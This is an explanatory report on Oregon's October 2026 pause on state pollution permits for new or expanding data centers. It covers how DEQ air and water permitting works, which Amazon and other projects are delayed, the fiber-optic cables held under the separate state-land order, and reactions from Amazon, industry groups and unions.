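# Reactions to Oregon's October 2026 pause on data center permits

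## What the governor ordered in October 2026 and which permits it stops

On 9 October 2026 Oregon governor Tina Kotek, who was running for reelection, told the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. Developers need DEQ's permission to build a large data center, so the pause in effect halts most large projects in the state, on private as well as public land. A month earlier Kotek had issued a narrower order that stopped state agencies from leasing or selling state property for data centers. Press reports have called both measures a moratorium, but they affect different projects.

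A data center is a building full of computer servers that store and process other people's data, such as films, business records, airline bookings and artificial intelligence models. The industry calls the largest ones hyperscale. Ehrlich (2026), in *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon's air quality*, described a hyperscale Amazon site outside Umatilla that draws more than 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 homes. Counts of Oregon's data centers vary because one campus can hold several buildings. Loyd (2026), in *Data Center Air Quality Permitting*, listed 39 campuses with DEQ air permits in July 2026: 16 in Hillsboro, outside Portland; 16 around Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla; four around Bend and Prineville in central Oregon; and three in The Dalles, on the Columbia River. Counting buildings instead gives eastern Oregon a larger share. Ehrlich counted about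 40 in Hillsboro, many of them small; about 13 hyperscale buildings in Prineville; and about 45 in the Lower Umatilla Basin, the part of Morrow and Umatilla counties along the Columbia, where Amazon is by far the main owner.

### Why a data center needs DEQ's permission

DEQ's permits concern pollution, and a data center's air pollution comes from its backup generators. When the grid fails, batteries power the servers for about ten minutes. Operators then start dozens or sometimes hundreds of diesel generators, each about the size of a train car. Loyd put the state's total at 2,482 large generators with a combined capacity of 6,328 megawatts. In 2012 the combined capacity was 135 megawatts.

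These engines emit nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, soot and several toxic compounds. Their Standard Air Contaminant Discharge Permit caps the whole site's yearly emissions, sets emission standards for each generator and restricts running hours or fuel. Every data center in Oregon must also emit less than 100 tons a year of the main regulated pollutants. At that level, federal law would treat it as a major source of pollution and require a stricter permit.

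Most of the detail in such a permit deals with routine testing. Outside emergencies, a generator may run for at most 100 hours a year, and most permits allow less. Amazon says its own run for about 12. DEQ does not regulate emergency running at sites of this size, although emergency emissions count toward the 100 tons. OPB's *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) reports that the permits also don't state how much a site, or neighboring sites together, could emit during an outage. The air permit therefore does little to control what happens in a blackout, but it gives the state strong control over construction, because a company needs the permit to build the data center as well as to run it.

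Many data centers also use water for cooling and have to dispose of it afterward. *Water Quality Permitting for Data Centers* (Kucinski, March 2026) describes the options. A company can discharge treated water to land under a state permit, or to a river or other surface water under a federal Clean Water Act permit that DEQ issues. Each permit has a standard version for smaller volumes and a site-specific version for larger ones, with the dividing line at 25,000 gallons a day for land and 500,000 for surface water.

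Data centers can instead send their wastewater to a city sewer, as some do in Portland, The Dalles, Hillsboro, Hermiston, Boardman and Umatilla. In those cases the city issues the data center's permit, and city officials have to consider how much water will arrive, how hot it will be and whether it needs extra treatment. But a city's treatment plant has its own DEQ permit, and a large new customer can force the city to ask DEQ to change that permit.

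### One application, from filing to decision

PDX194, an Amazon data center near Hermiston, reached the public stage of the air permit process in April 2024 after going through the steps typical for a new project.

The company first files an application with DEQ, along with an inventory of expected emissions and two analyses. The first is a health risk assessment, which a state program called Cleaner Air Oregon has required of new facilities since 2018. The second, required since 2021, must show that the company's exhaust will not push the surrounding air past legal limits for pollutants such as nitrogen dioxide. Companies usually do this by modeling how the exhaust will spread from the stacks across the neighborhood.

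Since 2025, DEQ has offered a shorter permit process to companies that fit their main backup engines with a full set of pollution controls. These applicants can skip the site-specific modeling if they keep nitrogen oxides below 50 pounds an hour during testing, for instance by running only two engines at a time. They can also use a simpler tool for the health assessment. By the end of July 2026, the agency had issued no permits this way, though Loyd reported growing interest.

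DEQ staff then check the company's figures, and the company may have to revise them. For example, in a health risk review of PDX-4, an older Amazon site in Boardman with 98 generators, DEQ received a revised assessment on 12 December 2025 and approved it five days later. For PDX194, DEQ concluded that the emissions met its health standards without further controls, and it wrote a draft permit with conditions to keep them within those standards.

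Next, DEQ publishes the draft and asks for comments. The notice for PDX194 invited comments by email or mail until 22 April, six days after the newspaper ran it (Hermiston Herald, *DEQ requests comments on air quality permit for Hermiston data center*, 2024). Residents can also press for a hearing. They have done so over a newer Amazon project in the Boardman area, whose comment period opened in early September 2026, according to *Kotek's push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* (Sierra, 2026).

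After the public comments, DEQ makes the decision, and its director has the final say. County approval does not replace the state's pollution permits. In March 2026, for example, Morrow County's planning commission approved the land use for another Amazon campus, PDX 154, beside the Boardman airport. *Amazon plans another data center southwest of Tri-Cities* (Beaver, 2026) describes a plan for four buildings and two wastewater evaporation ponds of two acres each.

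### The letter to DEQ

Kotek sent her instructions in a letter to DEQ director Leah Feldon, replying to a 6 October update on the agency's air permitting process, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). She told Feldon to pause water pollution permits as well as air permits for any new or expanding data center, and to stop processing requests from cities and counties to renew or modify their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers. The pause covers both state and federal permits, according to Alex Baumhardt's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026), which The Corvallis Advocate reprinted from the Oregon Capital Chronicle.

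Without the instruction about cities and counties, a company might have avoided needing its own water permit by sending its wastewater to a municipal plant and having the city ask DEQ for any changes the plant's permit needed. The letter blocks those changes too, so a local government's application can be held up even though the government is not building a data center.

Kotek said the "time limited pause" would let her "evaluate and digest" the coming recommendations of her Data Center Advisory Committee and would leave room for reforms in the 2027 legislative session. In the passage both news outlets quoted, she did not cite a finding that any particular project would pollute too much. That fits the order's breadth, since it covers a whole class of applicants regardless of the merits of their applications. OPB's account mentions no exception for companies that install the cleaner generators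 DEQ has been trying to encourage.

Kotek convened the committee in January 2026 to advise on the growth of data centers, not to stop them. In early August the Oregon Governor's Office, in *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*, still described the committee's task as helping Oregon benefit economically while holding down utility costs and environmental damage. A July letter from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) lists the seven members. The co-chairs are Margaret Hoffman of the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, and Michael Jung, an energy and climate policy specialist. The others are two university teachers, an investor, the director of a business group concerned with climate, and Dan Dorran, who chairs the commission of Umatilla County, which later challenged the permit pause in court.

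Air pollution became one of the committee's topics only in July, after OPB had asked the governor's office about diesel generators, Ehrlich reported. The committee was due to produce a draft with a cost-benefit analysis by mid-September and a final report by October, according to News From The States. Instead, it issued a preliminary paper in September and postponed its recommendations until the end of the year. The legislature convenes in January, so a pause that lasts until July gives lawmakers roughly the first half of 2027 to act on the recommendations.

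Kotek did not announce the letter. It became public on Tuesday 13 October, four days after she sent it, when Oregon Rural Action circulated it by email. The nonprofit, based in La Grande in eastern Oregon, had been calling for a three-year statewide moratorium. OPB then obtained the correspondence between Kotek and Feldon from the governor's office. Kotek was due to face her Republican opponent, Christine Drazan, in the last debate of the campaign on the evening of 13 October. Drazan had repeatedly attacked Kotek for earlier supporting tax breaks for data centers.

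### How DEQ applies the pause

DEQ staff still work on draft permits for data centers, but they stop when a draft reaches the public comment stage, agency spokesperson Antony Sparrow said in OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek's data center pause* (2026). If PDX194 had been under review this autumn, Amazon could still have submitted its health assessment, and DEQ could have checked it and prepared a draft permit, but the process would have stopped before a decision.

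How long the pause delays a company therefore depends on how far its application had got. A project that filed in the autumn of 2026 may lose little time if its review would have lasted into the following summer anyway, while one with a finished draft in October loses nearly nine months. Amazon's proposed hyperscale data center in Boardman appears to be in the second group, since its comment period had opened a month before Kotek wrote to Feldon. For drafts still waiting to go out for comment when the pause ends, DEQ would have to hold the comment period and consider the replies before issuing permits.

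Sparrow's explanation leaves some uncertainty about requests from cities and counties, because Kotek's instruction was to stop processing those applications. In November, the city of Umatilla and Umatilla County petitioned a judge to make DEQ resume processing data center permits, but by Sparrow's account, part of that work never stopped.

The order's wording covers new and expanding data centers, so it appears to exclude those already running, which can keep operating and testing their generators under their current permits. Neither OPB nor The Corvallis Advocate reported any instruction to revoke permits that DEQ had already issued, so a company with all its permits should be able to keep building. At existing sites, adding a building with its own row of generators is plainly an expansion, but replacing old engines with cleaner ones of the same size might not be, and the published accounts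 of the letter do not settle the point.

Counties and cities also keep their own powers over land use. During the pause, they can approve or refuse a data center or impose a local moratorium on applications, but they cannot issue the paused state permits.

### The earlier order on state land

The state-land order grew out of a dispute in Salem, the state capital. In late July, residents learned that California developers planned a $5 billion data center there, partly on land the state was about to sell. Kotek canceled the sale of the 32-acre parcel on 30 July, but it was unclear whether that would stop the project (Dake, 2026, *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center*).

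On 8 September Governor Kotek extended the policy to all state property. Her chief of staff, Emerald Bogue, wrote to state agency heads telling them to pause any pending data center requests and report back by 14 September, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026). *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, from the Oregon Governor's Office, gave the full scope and the end date.

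| | State-land order | Permit pause |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 |
| Who received it | All state agencies | DEQ's director, Leah Feldon |
| What stops | Unapproved leases, easements, rights-of-way, land-use permits and sales of state property for data centers | Air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers, and changes to city and county wastewater permits to accommodate them |
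| Where it applies | State property | Public and private land |
| End date | 1 July 2027, unless the governor or legislature acts sooner | July 2027 |

The state-land order affected few planned projects. Tamra Mabbott, Morrow County's planner, told Sierra that she did not think any data center planned in the county involved state land. David Sykes, who chairs the county commission, said the state could do as it liked with its own property, but decisions about private land belonged to local government. The Corvallis Advocate reported, citing Kotek's office, that by mid-October no state agency was considering a data center on state property. Of the two measures, the permit pause was the first to have a practical effect on the projects companies were planning in eastern Oregon.

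The October pause was also surprising, given what Kotek had said about her powers. When she endorsed local moratoriums in early August, her office said the state had no authority to enact one for all of Oregon, and the September announcement repeated this. Speaking to protesters outside the Capitol on the day of that announcement, she came out in favor of a statewide moratorium but presented the state-land order as the limit of her authority. "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law," she said, as quoted in KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). She added that the legislature needed to step up the following year.

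Formally, the permit pause is less than the moratorium the governor had said she could not impose. It is an instruction to one agency about one set of permits, and it does not forbid construction by a company that already has them. For a company still waiting for its permits, the pause differs little from a moratorium. The city of Umatilla and Umatilla County have gone to court over whether a governor can give DEQ such an instruction without first changing the agency's rules.

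## Projects delayed, in doubt or still going ahead

The permit pause appears to have stopped at least one large project, Amazon's proposed hyperscale data center near Boardman, in Morrow County. Several proposals at earlier stages are in doubt, while data centers that already have permits can continue. Separately, the state-land order has held up 20 applications to bury fiber-optic cable along highways. As of early December 2026, no company was known to have canceled an Oregon project or moved it to another state because of the permit pause.

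### Amazon's Boardman data center

In early September, DEQ opened public comment on a proposed air permit for the Boardman data center, Sierra reported. Oregon Rural Action said in a statement in The Corvallis Advocate that the permit was still under review when the pause came.

Amazon will probably not get a decision before July 2027, because DEQ now stops work on a draft permit once it reaches public comment. This is an inference from what a DEQ spokesperson told OPB, the state's public broadcaster, in November about the agency's general practice, not from a DEQ statement about this permit. Oregon Rural Action said only that the pause could affect the project.

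The project is probably PDX 154, the campus beside the Boardman airport that Morrow County's planning commission approved in March. The match is uncertain because Amazon had sought approval for another campus beside the same airport two years earlier, according to minutes from Morrow County (2024). For PDX 154, Beaver described four buildings of 190,000 to 218,000 square feet each, 816,000 in all. Amazon also planned a building for industrial water, an eight-acre stormwater pond and a septic drain field. The site is about 3.7 miles west of Boardman's urban growth boundary, according to a planning packet from Morrow County (2026).

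If the project is PDX 154, it may also need a water permit. The plan includes ponds where wastewater would evaporate, and the county approved it on the condition that Amazon limit the effects of its wastewater and stormwater. Press accounts mention only the air permit, but Amazon cannot build without it.

Amazon has criticized the pause but was still seeking local support four weeks after Kotek's letter. On 5 November its representatives and county officials held an event in Boardman to promote data centers, with displays on how they work and how companies get them approved. County commissioner Gus Peterson said turnout was better than he had feared but lower than he had hoped (OPB, *Morrow County data center growth brings both promotion and pushback*, 2026).

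It is unclear how many other applications DEQ has stopped. Sierra's September article mentioned only one new project under development in Morrow and Umatilla counties, where more than 50 data centers were already online. Loyd's figures for backup generators allow a rough estimate of how much the pause could delay statewide. The generator capacity DEQ had permitted at data centers grew by 769 megawatts in 2024 and by 627 in 2025. At the average rate for those two years, a nine-month pause would delay about 520 megawatts, equal to 8% of the total permitted as of July 2026.

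### Fiber-optic cables held up by the state-land order

The Oregon Department of Transportation has put at least 20 applications for fiber-optic cable on hold because of the state-land order of 8 September, not the permit pause. The companies want to bury cable beside state highways, which requires a right-of-way on state property.

Three companies filed all 20 applications, according to records described in OPB's *Fiber, broadband projects by Oregon highways on hold* (2026).

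| Company | Applications on hold | Where the cable would go | The company's other business in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zayo Group | 9 | From Morrow to Multnomah County, and between Wheeler and Clackamas counties | In 2025 it finished a 622-mile route linking data centers in Prineville and Umatilla to Reno, Nevada |
| Lumen | 9 | Wasco, Umatilla, Baker, Lincoln, Linn and Malheur counties | Owns six data centers in Oregon, including ones in Portland, Eugene and Bandon |
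| Intermountain Infrastructure Group | 2 | Into Umatilla County | Owns no data centers in Oregon; planned to finish a fiber corridor across the Pacific Northwest in 2026 |

Officials suspected a connection to data centers because the companies wanted to install so much cable. Kevin Glenn, a spokesperson for the transportation department, said the department had asked each company to describe its projects so staff could work out whether they were "specific to data centers." It set no deadline for replies, and Glenn said the timing depended on the companies.

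That question may be hard to answer because all three companies own networks that connect data centers but also serve cellular providers and other customers. A cable to Umatilla County could carry an Amazon data center's traffic along with local phone calls. The state-land order covers property requests for data center projects, so the department will have to decide how much of a cable's use must come from data centers for the order to apply.

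All 20 applications were on hold as of 28 October. It is unclear whether the department has released any since then. Applications that the department judges to be for data centers could stay on hold until 1 July 2027, when the state-land order ends.

Kotek's office told reporters in mid-October that no state agency was considering a data center on state land or property. That may have been true of data center buildings, but the transportation department was reviewing cables that might serve them.

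### Proposals in doubt

Amazon's largest potential project in Oregon is also near Boardman, on 1,300 acres that it bought from a dairy operation. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, reported that the consulting firm Johnson Economics had submitted a proposal to Morrow County for an "exascale" campus, a category well above hyperscale. The campus would have 16 to 20 buildings of 250,000 square feet each, making it five or six times as large as PDX 154. Johnson Economics estimated that it would require an investment of $8 billion to $12 billion and up to 1 gigawatt of power, about ten times as much power as the hyperscale site outside Umatilla.

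The county has set aside a 1,300-acre zone for data centers and another of 300 acres, according to *Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee*, an April presentation (Mabbott, 2026). But Amazon told GeekWire that its plans for the land were not final, and OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2026) still described the campus as a possibility in August. The project was therefore uncertain before the pause began. If Amazon is still deciding what to build, a pause that ends in July 2027 may delay the project little or not at all, and any new laws passed before then could matter more.

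A second proposal is on federal land near Hermiston, where the California energy company Copia Power wants to build the Charlestown Data Center and battery storage on 106 acres belonging to the Bureau of Land Management. It would be Oregon's first data center on federal public land. OPB's *Data centers proposed on federal land in Eastern Oregon, Western states* (2026) reports at least 12 such proposals in six western states, covering more than 17,500 acres. They follow an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in July 2025 to speed up data center construction, partly by opening federal land to it.

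Copia applied several months after Trump's order and sent the bureau a draft development plan on 8 May 2026. In September, the company declined to comment on the project. Kotek's state-land order does not affect it because the state does not own the site.

The permit pause covers public as well as private land, so it probably applies to Copia's proposed data center, although OPB's October account of the pause did not discuss the proposal. Data centers need the air permit because of their diesel generators, so a site that used only batteries for backup might not need one. Copia has not said publicly how it would power the data center during an outage.

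Other sites are at an earlier stage, or their status is unclear:

- **Hermiston.** The city council voted in September 2025 to annex 800 acres in order to attract more data centers, as Sierra (2025), in *Hermiston clears the way for data center industry*, reported. A company that wants to build there now would need DEQ's permission, and the city could not get changes to its own wastewater permit to serve a data center.
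- **South of Boardman.** In 2023 Morrow County approved a change of zoning on about 274 acres of farmland, nine miles south of the city, for a data center of 1.125 million square feet. LCDC (2023), the state's land-use commission, then considered whether to let its staff appeal. It is unclear whether the project is still active.
- **Salem.** If the developers of the $5 billion project go ahead without the state land they had hoped to buy, the permit pause applies to them too.
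- **Umatilla County.** In their court petition, the county and the city of Umatilla refer to more than $1.2 billion of investment under negotiation. OPB's account of the petition does not name the companies or projects involved.

### Projects that can continue

Companies that already had their DEQ permits can continue. Amazon, for example, received the air permit for PDX138, a data center in Hermiston, on 25 September 2023, according to *30-0123 (PDX138) Generator Modeled Location Change Projects* (2024), a letter to DEQ from the environmental consulting firm Trinity Consultants. Hermiston's first data centers were still under construction two years later, so a company may hold a permit long before its buildings are finished. Work on such sites could continue for much of the pause.

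A company with a permit may still have to go back to DEQ if its design changes. The permit for PDX138 requires Amazon to reassess health risks before making certain physical changes to the site. Four months after Amazon received the permit, the consultants wrote to DEQ about new locations for the generators. Moving a generator does not obviously make a data center "new or expanding," but it is unclear from the published accounts of Kotek's letter how DEQ should treat such requests.

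County land-use reviews also continue. By April 2026 Morrow County had approved ten data center campuses, most with four or five buildings, and was reviewing one more application, according to Mabbott. It is unclear how many of the ten still lack a DEQ permit.

Copia's other project in the area, a 237-megawatt battery storage facility about six miles from Irrigon, is also under county review. The permit pause does not appear to cover it, since it is not a data center. A Copia subsidiary first asked the county for a meeting about the 40-acre site in December 2024 and applied in late September 2026. The application was still pending in early November. OPB's *Company known for building data centers eyes battery farm site* (2026) found nothing in the records showing how the facility relates to the data center Copia has proposed on federal land. Peterson, the county commissioner, hoped approving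 the facility would help data centers rely less on diesel generators.

### Amazon's plans in Washington

*Amazon plans its first data centers in Washington state* (Stiffler, 2026) reported on 4 November that the company had proposed campuses in Walla Walla County and the Tri-Cities, both a short way north of the Oregon border. Both plans began before Oregon's permit pause, so the report's timing, less than a month after Kotek's letter, does not show that Amazon was moving projects out of Oregon.

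Amazon signed a letter of intent with the local port for the Walla Walla County project in November 2024, under the name Advance Phase LLC. Its role was public by April 2026, when Beaver mentioned it. Tri-Cities Business News described a plan for four phases of four buildings each. By the end of summer 2026, Amazon had applied to build the first campus, with three data center buildings on 134 acres. The county declared that application complete about five weeks before Kotek wrote to DEQ, according to Elkhorn Media Group's *Amazon’s proposed data center application deemed complete by Walla Walla County* (2026). The county had not yet made a final decision on the project.

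The second campus would be in West Richland, in the Tri-Cities area. The real estate firm Trammell Crow bought nearly 1,000 acres there in July 2026, and Amazon confirmed on 2 November that it was the buyer behind the $264 million deal. KIRO 7's *AWS emerges as buyer behind $264M West Richland data center land deal* (2026) reported that the site could hold up to 21 buildings, with three in the first phase. Amazon had not applied for any permits there at that point.

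Amazon could still use these sites for capacity it had meant to build in Oregon, particularly if lawmakers extend the pause or pass strict new rules. The West Richland project would be the easiest to adapt because it is at an early stage. Amazon has not announced any such change.

Idaho also has large proposals that predate the pause. Copia wants to build a data center on federal land in southern Idaho, and a subsidiary of the Nevada company Arevia Power has proposed one on more than 3,200 acres south of Boise. OPB reported on both in September, and neither is known to replace an Oregon project.

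### Warnings of cancellations

Companies and local governments have so far warned that Oregon could lose projects. Amazon said that the pause would cost the state jobs and billions of dollars in planned investment, and Umatilla argued in its petition that it "threatens to drive away" projects under negotiation. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, made a similar argument about the fiber applications, which would apply to the state-land order. None of them identified a project that a company had canceled or moved.

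Some decisions may not be public yet. The pause was only eight weeks old in early December, and companies often choose sites in private. Many local governments in Morrow and Umatilla counties have signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon, so residents might not learn of a project that the company dropped before applying for permits. If a company did leave, it could be hard to tell whether the permit pause was the reason, because Kotek also signed a bill in 2026 that pauses state tax breaks for data centers.

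## Amazon, the data center industry and the unions on investment and jobs

Amazon has warned that the permit pause will deprive Oregon of thousands of construction jobs, hundreds of permanent jobs and billions of dollars in planned investment, but it has not published a breakdown of those figures. No other large data center company appears to have commented on the pause. Oregon's unions do not appear to have commented either, although the building trades opposed earlier limits on data centers and many of their members are short of work. Labor is divided over data centers, and the state's largest teachers' union sued in June 2026 over tax breaks for data centers in Hillsboro.

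### Amazon's warning

Shannon Kellogg is vice president for public policy in the Americas at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. On 13 October, the day Kotek's letter became public, Kellogg told OPB that the order had come "abruptly, without meaningful stakeholder engagement" of the workers, businesses and local governments it would affect. The Corvallis Advocate's *Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2026) quotes Kellogg as saying the pause would "eliminate thousands of construction jobs, hundreds of onsite operational jobs" and halt billions of dollars in planned investment. Kellogg said it would also affect an important source of revenue for communities and small businesses.

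The complaint about consultation has some support. Kotek sent the letter unannounced, 15 days before public comments were due on the preliminary paper from her Data Center Advisory Committee. Rural leaders also said the pause had blindsided them, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026). The Office of Senator Ron Wyden listed an affiliation or profession for each of the committee's seven members, and none was with a union or a data center company.

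Amazon had chances to make its case before the pause. The committee held seven fact-finding meetings in nine months, and two Amazon managers spoke to a state House committee on 8 September, the day Kotek called for a statewide moratorium. One of them, Courtney Lee, called data centers "critical to how we live and work," and the two described the billions of dollars Amazon had invested in rural communities. An Amazon spokesperson did not reply when Sierra asked for the company's view of Kotek's call. Amazon therefore knew a month ahead that Kotek wanted a moratorium, but it had less reason to expect her to act alone, because she had repeatedly said she lacked the power.

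Advance notice can also defeat the purpose of a pause. When Hillsboro adopted a local moratorium in July, Mayor Beach Pace said the city had announced the meeting only a day ahead so that companies could not rush to file applications (Bartholomew, 2026, *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*). That risk was smaller with DEQ's permits, since a company that filed in September could hardly have expected a decision by October.

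Kellogg's figures are harder to assess because the statements that OPB and The Corvallis Advocate quoted do not include project names, the number of jobs each project would bring or a period for the investment. The "billions" might refer to the Boardman data center whose air permit is on hold. They might also include the much larger campus Amazon has considered building nearby, but Amazon's plans there were already unsettled. Counting that campus would make the loss look much larger but also much less certain.

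Other totals in the news measure different things. In *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban*, a story about the city of Umatilla, Udinmwen (2026) put the private funding under threat at $5 billion. Neither that total nor the $1.2 billion in the court petition is a breakdown of Amazon's figure.

Kellogg's word "eliminate" also goes further than the order does. If Amazon gets its permits after July 2027 and builds what it had planned, the jobs will come later. Oregon would lose them permanently only if Amazon canceled projects or moved them out of state, which it has not said it will do. Even with only a delay, an electrician who needed work this winter would lose months of pay and might leave the state.

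### The rest of the industry

The Data Center Coalition, which represents technology companies, said the holds on fiber-optic applications under the state-land order burdened companies that were following the state's rules and would discourage investment. Khara Boender, its West Coast director of government affairs, said in a statement reported by OPB that when agencies stop work "midstream" on projects that have followed the rules, it "sends a concerning signal" to companies considering long-term investment. Boender was talking about the fiber-optic applications, not DEQ's permits.

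Boender's reasoning also applies to the permit pause, particularly for a company whose application has reached public comment, because it has already paid for the required studies expecting DEQ to make a decision. A company that has not yet applied has much less to complain about, since it can wait and design its project to fit whatever rules the legislature adopts.

Hillsboro's moratorium, unlike Kotek's order, exempts data centers whose developers had already applied for land-use approval. A similar exemption in the order would have addressed much of the coalition's objection, but it would also have let DEQ approve projects under rules that lawmakers might change a few months later.

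Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft do not appear to have responded publicly to the permit pause. Earlier, four Democratic lawmakers and two candidates had proposed a three-year moratorium on large new data centers. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the coalition did not respond to questions about that proposal, according to Baumhardt (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers propose three-year moratorium on new large data centers in Oregon*. Google told Fortune (2026) that union members did most of the work of building its data centers, a claim that was not specific to Oregon.

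Nvidia, Adobe, NTT and Dropbox, which have sites in Hillsboro, do not appear to have commented on the permit pause either. In June, the first three did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the lawsuit over their tax breaks, and Dropbox said it could not comment. In eastern Oregon, Sabey Data Centers has said its Umatilla campus will require hundreds of skilled construction workers, according to ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*. It is unclear whether Sabey still needs a DEQ permit for that work.

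### The building trades

The electricians' union in the Portland area, Local 48 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), has been the most prominent labor supporter of data centers in Oregon. About 1,000 of its roughly 6,000 members were out of work in August, according to Willamette Week's *Portland’s Union Electricians Are Moving to Idaho at an Alarming Rate* (2026). Portland had few large construction projects, and little work remained at the chipmaker Intel, long a steady source of jobs. Hundreds of electricians were leaving for Boise, where work on a Micron chip plant expansion paid $65 an hour plus $200 a day. Others were going to data center projects in Reno, Nevada, and Kennewick, Washington.

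Electricians have more to gain from data centers than most trades do. The IBEW estimates that the electrical subcontractor receives 45% to 70% of a data center's construction budget. Some of that presumably pays for equipment, but the share helps explain why Local 48 has defended an industry that many Oregon voters dislike.

The union had opposed two earlier measures against data centers. On 3 March, UA Local 290, the Oregon State Association of Electrical Workers and IBEW Local 48 (2026) wrote to legislators that a pause on tax breaks for data centers would put work at risk in every construction trade. They said data center work had largely made it possible for the IBEW to open a training center in Deschutes County, in central Oregon. UA Local 290, which represents plumbers and steamfitters, had found lasting work in neighboring Crook County. "This work is not simply a one-time build," the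 unions wrote, because data centers also need maintenance, refurbishment and upgrades. They warned that members were already looking for jobs out of state, but the legislature passed the pause.

In July, three unions representing electricians, carpenters and other workers asked Hillsboro's city council not to adopt its moratorium. Chris Carpenter, Local 48's political director, told the council that the union could not overlook a chance to put hundreds of people to work "in their backyard." The council adopted the moratorium unanimously.

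Despite that record, Local 48 stayed silent on the permit pause, possibly because it had backed Kotek for reelection. Willamette Week's *Big Contribution From Electrical Workers Puts Kotek in a Difficult Spot* (2026) reported that the union gave her campaign $400,000 on 25 June, its largest contribution to any candidate since the state's campaign finance database opened in 2006. A day earlier, Kotek's Prosperity Council had released proposals for faster permitting and more industrial land. Carpenter said the union wanted to help a longtime friend of labor defeat her Republican opponent.

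Local 48 has not explained its silence on the pause. Kotek wrote to DEQ less than four weeks before the election, so criticizing the order then would have meant criticizing the union's own candidate, though the union has been willing to break with other politicians. In early July, it and Ironworkers Local 29 withdrew their endorsement of Portland city councilor Mitch Green, who opposed a water filtration plant and the remodeling of a sports arena. Local 48 could also be negotiating in private.

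"They want their folks to work," Kotek said of the IBEW in August. She promised that when data center development returned, "the jobs will be union jobs." She did not say how the state would ensure that, and the accounts of her October letter do not mention labor standards.

The Oregon Labor Federation, the state branch of the national AFL-CIO, has taken a position that could be consistent with either supporting or opposing the pause. On 18 August its executive board passed a resolution supporting "high-road standards" for data centers. The federation's president, Graham Trainor, said data centers would be a significant part of Oregon's economic future and that Oregonians should see "a meaningful return" when companies rely on public infrastructure and resources.

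The Washington State Labor Council's similar *Resolution In Support Of High-Road Standards for Data Center Development* (2026) calls for policies that create good union jobs, protect utility customers and safeguard natural resources. The Oregon federation could welcome the permit pause if lawmakers used the time to write such standards, or oppose it if members lost work and got nothing in return.

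### The teachers' lawsuit and other unions

The Oregon Education Association, the state's largest teachers' union, joined a lawsuit in June over property tax breaks for data centers in Hillsboro. The other plaintiffs include the conservation group 1000 Friends of Oregon, the watchdog group Tax Fairness Oregon and Hillsboro city councilor Kipperlyn Sinclair. They sued the city, Washington County, several local officials and seven technology companies, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Politicians Join State's Largest Teachers' Union to Sue Oregon Municipalities* (2026).

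The case concerns the months between the legislature's vote to pause new tax breaks and 6 June, when the pause took effect. The plaintiffs allege that the city and county approved 17 applications in March and April, some giving companies 25 consecutive years of exemptions. They argue that the law was meant to allow five years, that officials did not give proper public notice and that some exemptions would continue after the law authorizing them expires. Jody Wiser, the founder of Tax Fairness Oregon, said the aim was to block the new agreements, since the county would never recover the tax it had already given up.

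Hillsboro spokesperson Patrick Preston replied that city staff could not legally have rejected applications that met the state's requirements before the pause began. Washington County said it had reviewed the applications in line with state law. It is unclear whether the court has ruled since June.

The suit does not concern DEQ's permits, and the teachers' union, whose interest is in school funding, does not appear to have taken a position on the permit pause. Axios' *Oregon backlash to data centers grows* quotes the plaintiffs as writing that the incentives had left public education funding and local tax revenue "flat or worse." Teachers could gain from a data center that paid its full taxes, just as electricians gain from building one. The two groups' interests conflict mainly if companies would not build without the tax breaks, as the construction unions suggested in their March letter.

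Some public employees in Oregon have gone further than the teachers. Delegates from two Oregon chapters of the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME) helped submit a resolution to the union's national convention in August. The resolution, *Data Centers* (2026), opposes public subsidies for data centers and urges the union's affiliates to consider supporting state and local moratoriums "as appropriate." It also asks for prevailing wages, local hiring and registered apprenticeships, which construction unions want too. It is unclear whether the convention adopted it.

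National unions disagree along similar lines. In May the IBEW asked its members to lobby Congress against bans on data center construction, while National Nurses United endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a national moratorium. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reported that some unions also feared AI would replace their members or let employers monitor them. In June the AFL-CIO's convention called for companies to build data centers with union labor and pay their share of energy and water costs, demands that most of its affiliates could accept.

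### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

The best available job figures for Oregon come from the consulting firm ECOnorthwest, whose estimates the advisory committee used in its September paper. Data center construction had directly created about 3,900 jobs and $980 million in labor income, according to McNamara (2026), in *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line*. McNamara also gave ECOnorthwest's preliminary estimates for data centers already operating:

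| Type of job | Jobs | Labor income |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: work in the data centers | 2,630 | $622 million |
| Indirect: work at their suppliers | 4,200 | $335 million |
| Induced: work supported by employees' spending | 3,600 | $216 million |
| Total | 10,400 | $1.17 billion |

These numbers come from an economic model, not a count of employees. Only a quarter of the 10,400 jobs are in the data centers. The labor income is surprisingly high, at about $237,000 for each direct operating job and $251,000 for each construction job. An electrician on $65 an hour would earn about $135,000 in a full-time year before overtime. The estimates may therefore include benefits or, for construction, more than one year's work per job.

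Amazon's figure of "hundreds" of operating jobs looks plausible as a count of delayed jobs. At the recent rate of growth, a nine-month pause would delay new backup generator capacity equal to about 8% of what DEQ has permitted. If staffing grew in step with that capacity, about 215 direct jobs across the industry would start later than planned. The number could be higher, because some permitted generators are for data centers that have not opened and have few staff.

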